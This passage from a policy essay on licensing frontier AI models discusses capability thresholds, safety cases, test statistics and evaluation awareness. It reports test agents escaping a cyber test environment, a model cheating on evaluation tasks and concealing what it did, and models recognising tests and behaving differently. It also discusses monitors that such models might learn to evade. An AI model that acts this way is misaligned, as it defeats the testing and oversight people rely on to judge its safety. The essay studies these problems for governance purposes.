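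For the red lines on cyberattack, self-copying and help with weapons, a law could set a measured level that triggers stricter checks. For power-seeking and deception, where a measurement wouldn't settle the matter, it could require the developer to argue that its model doesn't cross the line.

### From measurements to zones

The Shanghai framework sorts models into three zones based on their test results. Green models may go into routine use with monitoring. Yellow models need stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. The developer of a red model should suspend development, deployment or both until it has reduced the risk. When Shanghai AI Lab tested 18 models in July 2025, none crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattack. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion. For biology and chemistry, the testers could not rule out that most models were in the yellow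 zone, and said they would need to study the threats in more detail before drawing firmer conclusions.

These results quickly became outdated. UK AISI reports that models could do apprentice-level cyber tasks in 2023, and that in 2025 they began to complete tasks that normally require a person with ten years' experience. In August 2026, Concordia AI announced in its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, that multiple models had crossed a key threshold on its own monitoring platform.

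The second version of the framework appeared in July 2026. Tse and colleagues adapted it for open-weight models in a document that Concordia AI wrote with Z.AI (formerly Zhipu). They judge a model by its capabilities, the setting in which it will be used, and who might misuse it, then compare these with how well society could withstand the harm. A model might be acceptable only in countries where companies that sell synthetic DNA screen their orders, for example. Tse and colleagues also want lower thresholds for open-weight models, because the developer loses most of its controls at release.

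This is probably a more accurate way to think about risk than a single score, but it is harder to put into a statute, since Tse and colleagues recommend a "holistic judgment" of these factors instead of a separate test for each. A developer starting a training run would have trouble knowing whether the finished model will be legal. The people making the judgement could change their minds as society's defences improved or got worse, and a court would find it hard to say they were wrong.

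American developers set their own thresholds and conditions for going past them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two main levels, High and Critical. OpenAI does not release a model at the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development, even if it has no plans to release the model. In cybersecurity, Critical roughly means that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. Anthropic divides the risks from chemical and biological weapons into CB-1, for help with known weapons, and CB-2, for help with new and potentially far more destructive ones.

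These thresholds are more specific than the Beijing lines, but the companies that wrote them also apply them. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decision. This process can block a release, but it isn't a licence because no government makes the decision. OpenAI now wants some of this to become law. Lehane (2026), writing on the company's behalf in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called for mandatory national safety regulation based on capability.

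### How far below the red line?

An early-warning threshold has to leave enough time to act. Suppose a government sets its red line for cyberattack at tasks that would take a skilled person 40 hours, and the length of task the best models can manage doubles every four months. If the authority needs eight months to examine a model, agree on safeguards and make sure they work, that length will quadruple in the meantime. The warning threshold must therefore be no higher than 10 hours, a quarter of the red line, for the safeguards to be ready by the time the best models reach 40 hours.

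If capability doubles every *d* months and the response takes *t* months, the warning level is the red line multiplied by 2 to the power of −*t*/*d*. The time *t* has to include the wait until the next test. A developer that tests every six months might measure 9.9 hours, just under the warning level, and not test again until the model or its successor can manage 28 hours, leaving only about two months before the red line. To be safe, the authority would have to plan for 14 months instead of 8 and set the warning level at about 3.5 hours.

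| Time from the last clear test to working safeguards | Warning level if capability doubles every 4 months | Warning level if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 71% of the red line | 82% of the red line |
| 8 months | 25% | 45% |
| 14 months | 9% | 25% |

Liu and colleagues cite early measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, which found that the length of tasks AI agents complete half the time doubles every seven months. The figures in the table are reliable only if growth is steady. They also make sense only for a quantity like task length, where half as much has a clear meaning, and not for a biology exam score, where a quarter of 90 per cent may be no better than guessing.

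The margin must be larger still to allow for measurement error. Bengio and colleagues argue that decisions that depend on a model not crossing red lines need "large safety margins", because a model that lacked a capability in the tests may show it in a slightly different setting or after later improvements. If a test can underestimate a model by a factor of two, the authority should halve the warning level, which brings it down to 5 hours in the eight-month example.

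However, with a warning level as low as 3.5 hours, the authority might have to examine dozens of models, most of which will never be dangerous. Staff who could have spent months on the most dangerous models would spend a week on each one instead. The authority could avoid some of this by working faster. With continuous testing, an authority that could respond within two months could wait until models reached 28 hours. This is a practical argument for the fast-acting, technically skilled institutions that Bengio and colleagues want, and it applies equally to a company's own safety committee.

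### Requirements that switch on by themselves

In many places, a restaurant that grows beyond a certain number of seats must have a second fire exit. The council set this requirement when it wrote the rule, so it doesn't vote on each restaurant. Owners who stay below the limit don't have to pay for the extra door.

Bengio and colleagues propose that legislators pass strict requirements in advance, to take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capability milestones. If progress slowed, the requirements would relax. The political attraction is that people who expect powerful AI within three years and people who expect it in thirty can support the same law, because the strict rules will hardly ever apply if the sceptics are right. Legislators also avoid having to pass a law in the middle of a crisis, when they would have little time to think and the companies concerned would have the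 most to lose.

"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" is less clear about how requirements would relax than about how they would tighten. Slower progress would delay the next capability milestone, but a model that had already reached the previous one would keep its abilities. The paper may mean that fewer models would ever face the strict rules. It may also mean that regulators would loosen some rules once protections improved, as with the special powers over exceptionally capable systems.

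Bengio and colleagues wanted the big companies to publish detailed commitments about what they would do if they found particular red-line capabilities in their systems. These commitments would serve until governments set risk thresholds, and regulators would use the best of them, along with other evidence, to write standards for everyone. This would bring the companies' expertise into the law, and it is a good idea as long as at least one company sets a strict example. But companies have a reason to promise less if they know their promises may become law for all, although a company that can easily meet a high standard might welcome one that its rivals would struggle to meet.

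Other experts have given companies a more direct role. According to Concordia AI's summary of a December 2024 workshop in Singapore, participants wanted companies and risk-assessment bodies to develop the thresholds in consultation with experts and government authorities. They also thought formal testing standards might be premature while the science was still developing. But an automatic trigger needs a defined measurement, such as whether a model completes eight of ten specified attacks, because people can disagree about whether it is "dangerous at hacking". Even then, the results become harder to interpret if developers train their models on those attacks.

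A legislature could name the capability in the law and let an expert agency choose and replace the tests. Restaurant rules based on seating don't need such tests because anyone can count seats. For AI, someone still has to announce that a model has reached the milestone. If the developer does this, the trigger is automatic only when the developer is honest. If a minister does, the political fight that the automatic trigger was meant to avoid returns as an argument about test results.

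### Why release is too late

The Ditchley, Beijing, Venice and *Science* texts all extend oversight to training in some way, rather than limiting it to a check at release.

These demands looked like extra caution about a remote danger in 2024, but much more ordinary after the summer of 2026. In July, agents in an internal OpenAI cyber test got out of the test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes the episode as an unreleased model reaching external systems. A licence for release would not have prevented this, because OpenAI had not asked to release anything. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had reached real organisations' systems during badly configured tests.

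The incident is awkward for advocates of testing because the harm arose from the test itself. To find out whether a model can carry out a serious cyberattack, testers have to let it try, often with its usual safeguards off. A government that makes such tests compulsory will increase their number, so it needs a containment rule in place before the first test, much as a laboratory has to secure its freezers before it receives dangerous viruses. The scientists who signed the open letter of October 2026 asked for standards of this kind.

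OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, a statement from August 2026, similarly acknowledges that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as they become more capable. OpenAI had early evidence that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might be at the company's Critical level for cybersecurity. It applied its strictest security requirements to all work with Astra and reported that a significant number of training and evaluation jobs would stay paused until it had moved them to safer systems. It moved safety and alignment jobs first. A licensing authority would face the same problem, because stopping all work on a dangerous model would also stop work to make it less dangerous.

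OpenAI also paused training. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, it stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, while it trained smaller models, checked its safeguards and gathered more evidence of alignment, and restarted that run on 28 August. For a short time, one of the most advanced developers gathered evidence before training further, roughly as the Venice signatories had imagined, but OpenAI itself decided how much evidence was enough and whether it had met that standard.

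This is good evidence that a gate before training is feasible, but weaker evidence that companies will adopt one without a law. OpenAI acted after a public embarrassment, at a time it chose, and the delay lasted only weeks. Nobody knows what it would have done if the evidence had taken a year to gather and a competitor had been about to overtake it.

### Checks during training

Training software regularly saves copies of a model, called checkpoints, which testers can evaluate. A regulator might require a test before training starts, using smaller models to predict how the large one will turn out, and another each time the model's predicted capability has grown by an agreed amount. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that developers' policies already typically provide for evaluations during training, as well as before and after deployment.

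It is hard to decide whether training should stop during testing, because stopping leaves expensive chips idle and continuing means the results describe an earlier version of the model. If training continues, the authority again needs a margin to allow for changes since the test. The Venice wording, under which experts would approve the safety case "prior to" further training, implies a stop. The Ditchley wording would allow either.

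A half-trained model may also do badly on a test because it has not yet been fine-tuned to follow instructions. If a tester asks it to break into a server, it may write about servers instead of attempting the task. Testers can address this by briefly fine-tuning the checkpoint first. They may still miss something, since new capabilities appear unexpectedly as developers scale up their systems and people often discover them only after release, as Bengio and colleagues warn. A check during training therefore reduces the chance of a surprise and makes the final check easier, but does not replace it.

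### Internal use

A developer may use a finished model for months before releasing it to the public. Its engineers are likely to give the model access to their code and computers, where it is most useful to them. A failure there could be worse than one in a customer's chat window, because a model that can alter the company's software might interfere with the safeguards or with the training of the next model.

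OpenAI has reported that one of its models for long tasks took misaligned actions during internal use. The company then built a monitor that can pause a session and alert the user. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier cases, the monitor caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged those it missed to be of low severity. This is encouraging, but OpenAI chose the cases and graded the results itself, and the employee who decides whether to continue after a warning also wants the work finished.

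The documents don't make clear whether "deployment" includes use by the developer's own staff or only release to customers. The Venice signatories wanted developers to show that the systems they "develop or deploy" will not cross red lines, which does cover internal use. But their approval clause mentions only further training and deployment, so a developer that had finished training could argue that it needed no approval to use the model internally. A short addition saying that deployment includes internal use would close this gap.

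The gap matters in practice because companies have adopted similar limits. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company handles the risks covered by the Californian and European laws, applies to models deployed externally. It extends to internal use only in some cases, where a model might get around the people and systems that oversee it. That is the most alarming internal risk, but the framework does not obviously cover an employee who uses an unreleased model to plan a cyberattack.

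An authority could also overreach by requiring permission every time engineers try out a new version. Engineers and safety researchers would then spend much of their week waiting. A reasonable rule might exempt models below the early-warning threshold. For models above it, the rule might require the developer to show, before wide internal use, that it can monitor the model and shut it down.

### After release

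The Venice signatories also argued that no amount of testing before release is sufficient. Advanced AI systems will increasingly deal with other AI systems as well as with people, which may create risks that nobody can predict by testing one model alone. Two shopping agents might each behave properly in a laboratory but push prices up when they interact. The signatories suggested continuous automated checks of a model's behaviour, central databases of incidents, and reports on where companies are building AI into critical systems such as power grids.

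They also proposed using software to check, while a released model is running, that each assumption in its safety case still holds, and to shut the model down if one does not. One such assumption might be that the model has no access to laboratory equipment. Such checks are feasible for a model on the developer's servers, at least for assumptions that software can check. With open weights, they depend on whoever runs the copy, who can remove them.

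Monitoring can also show that a model needs a new test. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers retest the affected parts after any material change in training data, training methods, design, tools or form of release. For example, a model that passed as a chatbot would need new tests when its developer let it operate a computer. Without such a rule, a developer could obtain permission for a modest product and then gradually update it into something the authority would have refused.

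The rule needs to allow some changes without a new licence, because developers change their models constantly and most changes are harmless. The authority could ask for a short notice of each change and require a full test only when the change might move the model past a threshold. At first, the developer would have to judge which changes those are, since nobody else knows what it has changed.

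## What tests can show, and why developers must make a safety case

Tests of AI models are much better at finding danger than at ruling it out. This imbalance is the basis of Bengio and colleagues' three-step argument for putting the burden of proof on developers.

1. A test can demonstrate that a model has a dangerous capability, but it cannot reliably show that the model lacks one.
2. A decision that depends on a model not crossing a red line therefore needs a large safety margin.
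3. Since tests easily miss problems, society cannot treat powerful new models as safe until someone proves them unsafe. The developer must show that its plans keep the risks within acceptable limits.

A food inspector has the same difficulty. A swab that grows salmonella shows that the kitchen has salmonella, but one that grows nothing only shows that one patch of worktop was clear that morning. The inspector therefore also asks the owner for fridge temperature records and the cleaning routine. A developer's safety case plays a similar role for an AI model.

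### How much a clean result is worth

Suppose a model attacks a simulated network in ten test runs and fails each time. If its true success rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of ten failures in a row is (1 − *p*)¹⁰. At a true rate of 26%, that chance is about 5%. Statisticians call 26% the 95% upper bound, because at any higher rate ten straight failures would happen less than 5% of the time. For *n* runs without a success, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3 divided by *n* when *n* is large.

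| Runs, all failures | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Chance that a model with a 30% success rate passes | Chance that a model with a 1% success rate passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 34% | 97% |
| 10 | 26% | 3% | 90% |
| 59 | 5% | Practically zero | 55% |
| 100 | 3% | Practically zero | 37% |
| 300 | 1% | Practically zero | 5% |

A three-run test is close to useless, because a model that succeeds 30% of the time will fail all three runs, and so pass the test, about one time in three. Three hundred failed runs are much better evidence, but the success rate could still be 1%, which may be too high. An attacker who makes 300 attempts with such a model has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Testers therefore need many more runs than any attacker is likely to make, but a well-funded criminal group may be able to afford more than a public institute can.

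The formula also accounts only for random variation. It assumes that the testers give the model the same chance of success that a real attacker would. If their instructions are clumsy, or their software stops the model from using a tool it needs, the model may fail 300 times at something it could otherwise do. Another 300 failures on the same flawed test would halve the calculated bound without fixing the flaw. The bound applies only to one version of the model, with one set of instructions and tools, on one kind of task. Bengio and colleagues complained in 2024 that evaluations for dangerous capabilities were still spot-checks of this kind.

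### A simulated company network

The UK AISI built a test called "The Last Ones", in which a model attacks a simulated company network. The attack has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that this Anthropic model was the first to complete the whole attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. If its true success rate is 30%, a test of only three attempts would have had about a one-in-three chance of recording no successes.

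In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the earlier version. This difference could be due to chance. The 95% intervals run from about 7% to 65% for the earlier version and from 26% to 88% for the later one, and two versions that both had a true success rate of 45% would differ by at least three successes about a quarter of the time. The results on a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", are better evidence of a real improvement, because the later version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and the earlier version never did.

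Counting the steps a model completes gives a regulator more information than counting complete attacks. The first Mythos version averaged 22 of the 32 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 and never finished, so a pass-or-fail report would have shown no successful attacks and left out that it completed half the steps on average.

The institute's tests may underestimate the models, because results were still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt and an attacker who used more might get further. At that limit, a 300-run test would use up to 30 billion tokens. The tests may also overestimate the models, because the simulated networks had no defenders and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, but AISI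 could not say whether the model could attack well-defended ones. The first version's failure on "Cooling Tower," a test involving industrial control systems, showed little about its skill with industrial equipment, because the model got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes sceptics who think the alarm about these results was excessive. They point out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, and that no cyber catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's launch. This is a fair warning against treating a test score as a forecast of harm, but it is weak evidence that the models cannot do much damage. Safeguards, wary defenders or a lack of determined attackers would also explain a few months without a catastrophe.

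Tests also become too easy as models improve. The institute's collection of shorter hacking tasks includes only six that would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even when limited to 2.5 million tokens, a fortieth of what it had on the simulated networks. Without the limit, the best models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate how long a task they can complete. If an authority's hardest test is too easy, the authority can tell that a model is above the old threshold but not how far above.

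### Three answers from one evaluation

In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks to measure the model's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model completes in half of its attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software, for instance by using strategies that the task forbade, so METR had to decide how to count those attempts.

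| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, and the middle interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. Discarding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

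METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond other leading models and would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. An experienced evaluator can reasonably do this, but a court would find the reasoning harder to review than a number. If a law had set the limit at 40 hours, the developer could have cited the first row of the table and the authority could have cited the second.

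### Models that recognise a test

Developers want to know how a model tends to behave as well as what it can do. A test can show how a model tends to behave only if the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models can tell tests from real use. The researchers asked 12 models to classify 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. Each model answered up to five yes-or-no questions about each transcript, and the transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to an evaluation. The researchers then calculated, for each model, the chance that a randomly chosen evaluation would score higher than a randomly chosen transcript from real use. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect classification would give 1. The 12 models got between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the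 three closed-source developers in the study did better than its predecessors.

Li and colleagues corrected for two problems in their measurements. The questions that worked best for one model could be nearly useless for another, so a fixed set understated some models' ability. About 11% of the variation in scores for real conversations depended on which company's model had produced the conversations, which could change the ranking of the models being tested. The researchers measured only whether models can recognise a test when asked, and a model may have this ability but never use it while working on a task.

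Evidence that models consider, unprompted, whether they are being tested comes mostly from their written reasoning. Li and colleagues cite work by Apollo Research, which evaluates models for deceptive behaviour. Apollo found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of runs in some tests for scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Anthropic reported that the share for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training. These figures are minimums, because a model can recognise a test without writing that down. Forkast, a trade news site, reports that Apollo found such remarks in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The percentages alone are not enough to tell whether the newer model is less aware of tests or simply mentions them less.

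This could distort a licensing decision. Suppose a model takes some forbidden action in 10% of the situations it believes are real and in none that it recognises as tests. If it recognises nine tests in ten, the testers will see the action in about 1% of runs, a tenth of the true rate. More runs would make their estimate more precise but would not remove this error. They could correct it by multiplying by ten, but only if they knew what share of the tests the model had recognised.

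Researchers have begun to study evaluation awareness by changing the internal signals associated with it. In several studies that Li and colleagues summarise, these changes also altered safety-relevant behaviour, which is strong evidence that awareness affects test results, at least in the models studied. Testers can use the same method to check whether a model still behaves well when its awareness is suppressed, but they need access to the model's internal workings.

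The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concludes that reliable testing before release has become harder, because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Tests can also miss problems when a model is unaware that it is being tested. In one study described in the report, researchers adjusted models to sound warmer. The adjusted models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make mistakes such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their scores on standard benchmarks hardly changed.

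### From margins to the burden of proof

A regulator can build in a margin by basing its decision on the upper bound of the model's success rate instead of the test result. It might permit a release only if the testers are 95% confident that the model succeeds at a given attack less than 5% of the time. The testers would then need 59 runs without a success. A model with a true success rate of 1%, well within the limit, would fail this test 45% of the time. Large margins therefore stop some models that are safe enough, and developers can legitimately complain. Better testing is the remedy because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, a smaller chance of missing a dangerous capability allows a smaller margin.

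This rule accounts only for chance. Poor instructions, unrealistic tasks and evaluation awareness also need a margin, but nobody has a formula for it. Developers have responded to such doubts with precautions. According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues, several companies released models with additional safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

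The burden of proof determines what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. The model can be released if an authority has to prove that it is dangerous, but must wait if the developer has to prove that it is safe. Because competent testers can get 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 from a single evaluation, who bears the burden may matter more than exactly where the threshold is set.

Having to prove safety also gives developers a reason to pay for better tests. They would have a reason not to if they profited from uncertainty about whether their models were safe.

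However, if no test can reliably rule out a dangerous capability, developers cannot rule it out by testing either, and moving the burden of proof to them does not create new evidence. Read strictly, the requirement would amount to a ban on any model that might be dangerous. Bengio and colleagues avoid this by asking developers to keep risks within "acceptable limits", which is less than proof of harmlessness, and by letting them use evidence other than tests. This leaves open whether a written argument can make up for what the tests miss.

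### A small safety case

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues show what such an argument could look like for cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024). Some of them worked at the UK institute and the others at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. Their template starts with a broad claim, breaks it down into narrower claims that evidence can support directly, and lists "defeaters", ways the argument could fail.

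A much smaller version might start from the claim "this model cannot carry out a serious cyberattack". The developer would first have to specify what this means. It might define a serious attack as taking over a medium-sized company's network, and apply the claim to one version of the model with all safeguards switched off. It would then need to support at least five sub-claims.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption | What would falsify it |
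|---|---|---|---|
| The tests cover the easiest serious attacks | Records of past attacks; advice from the national cybersecurity agency | Attackers have no easier method that the advisers have missed | An incident or an expert reveals an easier route |
| A model that fails the tests would also fail in a real attack | Results of human hackers with different levels of skill | Models find the same tasks hard as people do | A model fails the tests but breaks into a real network with the owner's permission |
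| The model fails the tests | No complete attack in 300 runs, and few steps completed | The runs are independent and the scoring is correct | One complete attack |
| The testers drew out the model's full ability | Better tools, further training and larger budgets no longer raise the score | Attackers have no better tools or training data | Another team gets further with the same model |
| The model did not hold back | Further training produces no sudden jump; results fit the trend of earlier models | Further training would bring out a hidden ability | Users find an ability that the testers never saw |

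A developer might claim that Claude Opus 4.6 cannot take over a network because it completed no attack in ten attempts on "The Last Ones". With only ten runs, the upper bound on its success rate is 26%. The model also got halfway through the attack on average and made more progress with larger budgets, so the fourth sub-claim fails. An authority that read the whole argument would have good reason to send the claim back, but it would have accepted the claim if it had looked only for successful attacks.

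The second sub-claim is weaker than it looks. Goemans and colleagues suggest testing the easiest kinds of attack, reasoning that a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to be a serious concern elsewhere. That would be sensible for people, but AISI notes that models struggle with some tasks that experts do quickly, and can easily complete others that experts find hard. A model might therefore fail at an easy attack and succeed at a difficult one, so the developer would need to test some difficult attacks as well.

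The small case also leaves out new kinds of attack. Nobody can test for an attack that nobody has thought of, so Goemans and colleagues have the developer promise to monitor for new attacks after release, revise the safety case when it finds any, and take the model offline in an emergency. They warn that harm could occur before monitoring detects the attack, and that a developer has strong commercial reasons not to take its model offline.

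A safety case is useful to a regulator because it commits the developer to an argument that other people can challenge. An ordinary test report states that the model scored 40% on some set of tasks and leaves the reader to decide what that means, whereas in a safety case the developer has to explain why 40% is low enough. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) contains a similar sketch, built on the IDAIS red lines, and states that such a case might not be sufficient or sound even for near-term systems.

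### When a model becomes too capable

The small case is an inability argument, in which the developer argues that the model could not cause the harm even if someone removed every safeguard. Goemans and colleagues chose this type because it is the simplest and best understood, and in 2024 developers mostly relied on it for the models they released.

An inability argument, however carefully written, works only until the model can do the task. Before April 2025, no model could complete an expert-level task in the UK institute's hacking tests. A year later, Mythos Preview completed such tasks 73% of the time. A safety case based on failure at those tasks would have gone from sound to false in that time, and the developer could not have repaired it.

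The developer can make a narrower claim instead for a while. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on the day of the model's release in July, accepts that the two larger GPT-5.6 models can find software flaws and produce pieces of an attack. The company argues only that, in its tests, they could not carry out complete attacks on well-defended targets by themselves, and it places them below its Critical level on that basis. By August, OpenAI had early evidence that put even this narrower claim in doubt for its next model, Astra.

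After that the developer needs a safeguard argument, which is that the model could cause the harm but the protections around it will prevent this. OpenAI makes this argument for GPT-5.6 as well. It trains the models to refuse dangerous requests. Other software monitors the larger models' internal activity while they write an answer and can stop the answer. Some conversations go through a further scan, and automated systems check for suspicious patterns across many conversations. The company reports that it used over 700,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips to search for universal jailbreaks, ways of getting past the safeguards on many different requests.

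To support an inability argument, testers try to get the model to do something difficult, but for a safeguard argument they try to get past its defences. The developer can change those defences every week, and attackers keep looking for new ways through, so the developer has to keep testing for as long as the model is in use. A safeguard argument also depends on the developer controlling the model, so it largely fails if someone steals the weights or the developer publishes them.

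A developer has to test its layers of protection together, because testing each one separately does not show whether the same requests get past all of them. If three layers each stop 90% of harmful requests, one harmful request in a thousand gets through when the layers' failures are unrelated, but one in ten gets through when the same requests get past every layer. Bengio, Clare and colleagues report that attacks on safeguards now succeed less often than they did, but that the success rate is still relatively high.

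A third kind of argument, which Goemans and colleagues call trustworthiness, is that the model would reliably refrain from causing harm even if it were able to and nothing stopped it. Developers will need an argument like this if models become able to get around their safeguards. It depends almost entirely on evidence about how a model behaves when it does not detect a test, so evaluation awareness weakens it far more than it weakens an inability argument about misuse.

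### The demand for numbers

In Venice, the IDAIS signatories asked for a high-confidence safety case, which they described as "a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community" that the system's design is safe. This standard goes beyond a structured argument, and they called it common practice in other safety-critical engineering. They admitted that testing gives only a coarse-grained understanding of a model, so they did not expect test scores to be enough.

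Developers can quantify some things quite well. To forecast how GPT-5.6 Sol would behave after release, OpenAI took users' past conversations with GPT-5.5 and had the new model write a new final reply to each. It then counted the replies that broke its rules, and estimated that about 8.6 of every 100,000 replies would violate its harassment policy. To check the method, it simulated GPT-5.5 in the same way and compared the results with that model's real record. The median error was a factor of 1.2. A regulator could reasonably demand more measurements like this, with a known error.

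The method works because harassment is common enough to count and past conversations contain plenty of examples. Catastrophes are much rarer, which makes them harder to measure. To be 95% confident that something happens less than once in a billion replies, a developer would need about three billion replies in which it never happened. Even that rate might be too high. According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues, at least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week. If each of them got ten replies, a one-in-a-billion event would occur about seven times a week. Attackers also choose their requests deliberately, so measuring how often an event occurs in ordinary conversations reveals little about what someone could achieve by trying.

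Engineers in other fields get around this by using the known failure rates of parts such as valves and sensors to calculate, for example, how often all the valves in a system will fail together. A neural network has no parts with known failure rates, and researchers often cannot explain why it gave a particular answer. Bengio, Clare and colleagues therefore find that scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that a model will avoid specific harmful behaviours. They add that companies' safety frameworks typically lack the explicit numerical risk limits used in aviation and nuclear power.

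Goemans and colleagues used a qualitative limit, "no unacceptable cyber risk", because they thought a number would suggest a precision that did not exist. But they proposed that developers might one day give each claim a probability and combine the probabilities. In the small case above, if each of the five sub-claims is 95% likely to be true and they are independent, the chance that all five are true is 77%. To be 99% confident in the whole argument, the developer would need to be about 99.8% confident in each part. This exercise is useful because it shows how quickly small doubts add up, but the 95% would come from someone's judgement. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) examines Goemans and colleagues' template with Assurance 2.0, an established method for building safety cases and judging how much confidence they deserve.

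So no one can currently meet the Venice demand. It is also narrower than ordinary engineering practice, which lets a safety case rest partly on expert judgement. An authority that applied it literally would have to either refuse every model above the early-warning thresholds or accept invented numbers, which is probably worse. The authority could instead require numbers with error margins wherever a sound measurement exists, and require the developer to label everything else as judgement and name who made it.

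### The critics

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), who support safety cases, compare the AI versions with those from aviation, nuclear power and other industries. They argue that AI researchers have borrowed the name but left out much of the method. In other industries, engineers begin the safety case when they begin the design and update it until they retire the system. AI researchers mostly write about a case that a developer puts together once the model is finished, to justify releasing it.

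A safety case can prove more if the developer starts it before training. An aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and test flights are only one part of the evidence. A developer that starts its safety case after training can argue little more than that it looked for problems and found none, and clean test results are weak evidence of safety. Feakins and colleagues want developers to record decisions such as which training data they removed and why they chose a design whose reasoning is harder to read. Developers can explain these decisions even though they may not understand the model's internal workings.

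The York researchers also criticize the template itself. They object that Goemans and colleagues support the claim about new kinds of attack with evidence that the developer has monitoring and emergency plans, but don't explain how that evidence supports the claim. The objection is fair, because these measures may limit the damage from a new kind of attack but are not evidence that there won't be one.

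Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whose objections Feakins and colleagues discuss, thinks that writing safety cases is bad for a developer's thinking, because a team whose job is to argue that a model is safe will tend to look for support and explain away evidence against it. He would rather developers concentrated on collecting evidence. Goemans and colleagues recognise a version of this problem and recommend that outsiders check the choice of test tasks, because testers under commercial pressure may choose ones that the model does badly.

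Safety engineers call this danger "paper safety", in which a company produces an impressive document to justify a decision it has already made. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case organises the collection of evidence from the start, so Greenblatt's complaint applies to how AI researchers have used the method, not to the method itself. That answer is good in principle, but it depends on developers starting early and being willing to change their plans. A competitive company a few weeks from release has little reason to do either unless someone outside the company can reject its safety case.

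One proposal is to have a second team write a "risk case", which argues that the model is dangerous, so that the authority can compare it with the safety case. This could reduce confirmation bias, but Feakins and colleagues object that the British Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them, and that their inventors meant them to replace safety cases rather than accompany them. These objections are a reason for caution, but they do not show that a hostile reader is a bad idea. Such a reader could start from the list of defeaters, which will be more useful if people other than the developer also contribute to it.

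Even an outside evaluator may depend on the developer. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's account. METR understood this review to be a check for confidential information and reports that it did not change its conclusions as a result. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that rested on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. A licensing authority would need its own right to publish, or at least act on, what it finds.

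The hardest objection to answer is that there is no accepted method for showing that a highly capable model is aligned, meaning that it will reliably pursue the goals its developers intended. METR illustrates the problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI's monitoring had caught misbehaving in fairly obvious ways, including trying to conceal what it had done. METR found the detection reassuring, because a company that catches such behaviour would probably also notice something worse. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, since the model might have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks no ordinary evaluation before release can distinguish such a model from a safe one.

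Feakins and colleagues respond by sketching a safety case that covers deception, and their approach would at least bring in evidence from training, when a model's tendencies take shape. METR names practices that help, such as not training a model on its written reasoning, so that it has less incentive to hide its intentions there. These practices make a claim of alignment more believable, but a regulator still wouldn't know how much evidence is enough. For hacking or weapons, a regulator could still accept arguments based on a model's inability or on safeguards, because testers can show when a developer is wrong. But nobody yet knows how to check a safety case that depends on the model's good intentions.

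## What government evaluators need: access, staff and time

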